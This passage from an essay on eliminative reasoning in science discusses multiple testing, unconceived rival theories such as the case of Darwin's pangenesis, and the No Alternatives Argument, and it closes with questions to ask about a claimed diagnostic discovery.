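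Fresh data solve this problem. Once a search has settled on one hypothesis, *N* is 1 for any new test, however many candidates came before. The Ramanujan Machine calculates more digits after it finds a ten-digit match between two lists, because it used the first ten to select the formula and only later digits can test it.

An investigator who cannot collect more data can set some aside at the start, but the held-back data become less useful with repeated use. Suppose the investigator tries up to ten hypotheses on them, learns only whether each one passes every case, and stops at the first that does. *N* is then 10, and the investigator needs 53 cases instead of 30. If the investigator also sees which cases a hypothesis failed and repairs it to fit them, those cases no longer test the repaired version independently. *N* may have to include every repair the investigator could have made.

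Fresh data can also be too similar to the old data. Kepler's circular model of Mars's orbit gave the wrong distances but still passed its test on fresh observations, because these were all directions, like the ones he had fitted it to. UC Irvine's *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026) summarises a talk in which the philosopher Chris Smeenk made a similar point about tests of general relativity. Elimination works within a limited range of conditions, where quite different theories may give similar results. Tests under other conditions can distinguish them, provided a theory connects the two sets of results.

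### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Duhem pointed out that refuting one theory of light does not prove another. Even if Foucault's experiment had ruled out particles beyond doubt, light might still have been something other than a wave in a medium. Mill similarly thought there were probably a thousand further hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that this danger is real. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, and the evidence for Descartes's also supported Newton's, but in each case nobody had yet thought of the later theory. Stanford finds the same pattern in almost every field, and he concludes that today's best theories probably also have serious rivals that nobody has thought of and that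 fit the present evidence equally well.

Stanford is concerned with rivals that future evidence could favour over the accepted theory, if somebody thought of them. In other cases, no evidence could decide between the rivals. Newton's mechanics, for example, makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed. Stanford thinks such cases do little harm, because one can drop the claim about the universe's speed and keep everything else.

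One of his main cases is *pangenesis*, the theory of inheritance that Charles Darwin published in 1868. Darwin proposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules. These multiply, gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring, where they direct the growth of similar cells. The theory explained why children resemble their parents, why a feature could skip generations (gemmules could lie dormant), and why some animals regrow lost limbs.

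In pangenesis, the parent's body produces the child's features. In modern genetics, parent and child resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that Darwin never conceived of this kind of explanation, although it was compatible with the evidence he had. Darwin failed to see it as a serious competitor even when his cousin Francis Galton presented him with a version of it.

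Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, accept this account of Darwin but deny that biologists as a group made the same mistake. The English critic George Henry Lewes praised pangenesis as a way of organising the facts but objected that every part of it was an inference. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino complained that it relied on a series of unknowns: that gemmules exist, gather in the right places, direct growth and multiply. Both wanted evidence for gemmules besides the facts Darwin had invented them to explain.

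Novick and Scholl argue that biologists have long applied this standard, wanting separate evidence that a cause exists and can produce the effect before they accept it. Twentieth-century geneticists met the standard in stages, by tracing inherited differences to chromosomes and then to nucleic acids. This is a good reply where researchers can isolate the supposed cause and see what it does, but it helps less with remote subjects such as the early universe. It shows that many biologists could avoid believing pangenesis before the right alternative was found, but not that anyone would have thought of that alternative sooner.

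Other philosophers reply that modern scientific communities are less likely than earlier ones to overlook serious alternatives. Stanford answers in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) that professional careers, peer review and very large projects have made unorthodox theories harder to pursue. If he is right, a larger number of scientists will not necessarily explore a wider range of ideas.

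Philip Kitcher, a British philosopher, had argued that the possibility of a rival is no reason to doubt a theory, and that critics should produce an actual rival. Stanford uses history to argue that there is reason for doubt even without one. But his examples are theories for which a better alternative eventually appeared, so they cannot show how often no better alternative exists. Stanford accepts that the historical evidence is fallible.

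### What a long failure to find a rival shows

If many capable people have looked for an alternative to a theory and found none, perhaps few alternatives exist. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that such a failure raises the probability of the theory under these conditions:

- The failure bears on the theory only through the number of rivals. Anyone who already knew that number would learn nothing more about the theory from the failure.
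- The difficulty of finding a rival does not depend on how many there are.
- Having more rivals never makes failure more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
- Having more rivals never makes the theory more likely to be right.
- For at least two possible numbers of rivals, the smaller number makes both the failure and the theory's being right strictly more likely.

Here "right" means the theory agrees with all past and future observations. The proof does not concern truth in a stronger sense, because anyone can invent endless theories that differ only in ways nobody could observe. For the same reason, theories that make identical predictions count as one, and so do versions of a theory that differ only in the value of some quantity. The proof allows for infinitely many rivals, as long as their number is not certain to be infinite.

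The size of the effect depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or four. Its chance of being right is 90 per cent if it has none and 20 per cent if it has four, or 55 per cent overall. If four rivals exist, scientists have a 20 per cent chance of missing them all when the problem is easy and a 90 per cent chance when it is hard.

| What is known about the problem | Chance that the theory is right after scientists find no rival |
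|---|---|
| It is easy | 78% |
| It is equally likely to be easy or hard | 65% |
| It is hard | 57% |

In the middle row, the failure to find a rival also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50 to 61 per cent, a larger proportional increase than the one for the theory. Dawid and colleagues recognise this as the main weakness of the argument. Scientists may have found no rival because none exists or because the problem is too hard for them, and the failure alone may be stronger evidence that the problem is too hard.

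They suggest using a field's record to help judge whether a theory has few alternatives. If similar theories in the same research programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, that suggests there were few alternatives, because otherwise scientists would probably have picked a wrong one. For example, particle physicists had believed since the 1980s that only some form of the Higgs mechanism could explain their data, although they were not particularly confident in any one version. In 2012, experiments at CERN found a Higgs particle.

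Stanford also reasons from past experience, but he reaches the opposite conclusion because he looks at how often scientists missed a better theory. Which record is more relevant depends on how closely the present problem resembles the problems in each. Dawid and colleagues left this part of their argument informal.

### Supporting the list, or asking less of elimination

McCoy objected to eliminative induction because nobody had justified the list of hypotheses. He proposes treating the results of a search for alternatives as evidence about the list. He compares this with an Easter egg hunt. If a thorough hunt in a limited area turns up no more eggs, there are probably few left to find.

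The comparison works best when the area has clear limits and people have searched it well. After Einstein published general relativity, few physicists looked for other theories of gravity. When physicists later searched seriously, they found so many that Earman called them a "zoo". He concluded that earlier physicists had not been justified in giving Einstein's theory a high probability. McCoy agrees that finding many alternatives is evidence that still more exist.

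McCoy thinks scientists should use elimination differently depending on how strong their evidence is that a general theory has no serious rivals. If the evidence is strong, they can use observations to choose among versions of the theory and trust the result. If it is partial, they can still use elimination to work out how to develop the theory. If they have little or none, they should look for other theories before putting much effort into eliminating versions of this one.

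He places *cosmic inflation*, the theory that the universe expanded extremely fast at the very beginning, in the middle group. Observations have ruled out many versions of it, and satellites have confirmed its predictions about small variations in the oldest light in the universe. Smeenk is more sceptical because he thinks that other theories could make the same predictions and that inflation is flexible enough to fit almost any new observation. McCoy replies that none of the alternatives has yet earned much support of its own. But cosmologists have put far more work into versions of inflation than into alternatives, so many possible alternatives remain unexplored.

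Forber (2011) gives elimination a more modest task in *Reconceiving Eliminative Inference*, arguing that it helps to frame tests and is compatible with using probabilities to weigh the evidence. Most scientific evidence is statistical and seldom contradicts a hypothesis outright, so elimination is poorly suited to choosing a theory on its own. In gravity research, for example, experiments on how different materials fall gave physicists good reason to concentrate on metric theories, and measurements of γ and β could then show how well each one fit. The result still depends on which theories were on the list, but this view doesn't require claiming that elimination has proved the one that remains.

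### Questions to ask about a claimed discovery

Suppose researchers announce a rule for diagnosing a disease. A computer compared the levels of 1,000 substances in the blood of 100 people. It found that everyone with more of substance A than substance B had the disease, and nobody else did. A reader can ask:

- How did the researchers justify the hypothesis space? The computer considered only comparisons between two substances. If the sick people's samples came from one hospital and the healthy people's from another, the rule may be detecting a difference in storage. The researchers should say what other explanations they looked for and how hard they looked.
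- How many candidates could the search have chosen? There are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 possible rules of this form. With that many, 100 correct diagnoses protect only against error rates of about 17 per cent or more, at a 5 per cent risk. For a single rule chosen in advance, the figure would be 3 per cent.
- How did the researchers decide that a candidate had failed? If one error was enough, a mistake in the medical records could have eliminated the best rule. If they discarded samples as contaminated after seeing that the rule got them wrong, the perfect score means little.
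- What did they hold back for testing? If they kept no data aside, they need new patients. A perfect score on another 100 people would bring the figure down to 3 per cent, because the researchers had already fixed the rule. Those people should come from several other hospitals, with sick and healthy people at each, so that the new test can also expose a difference in storage.
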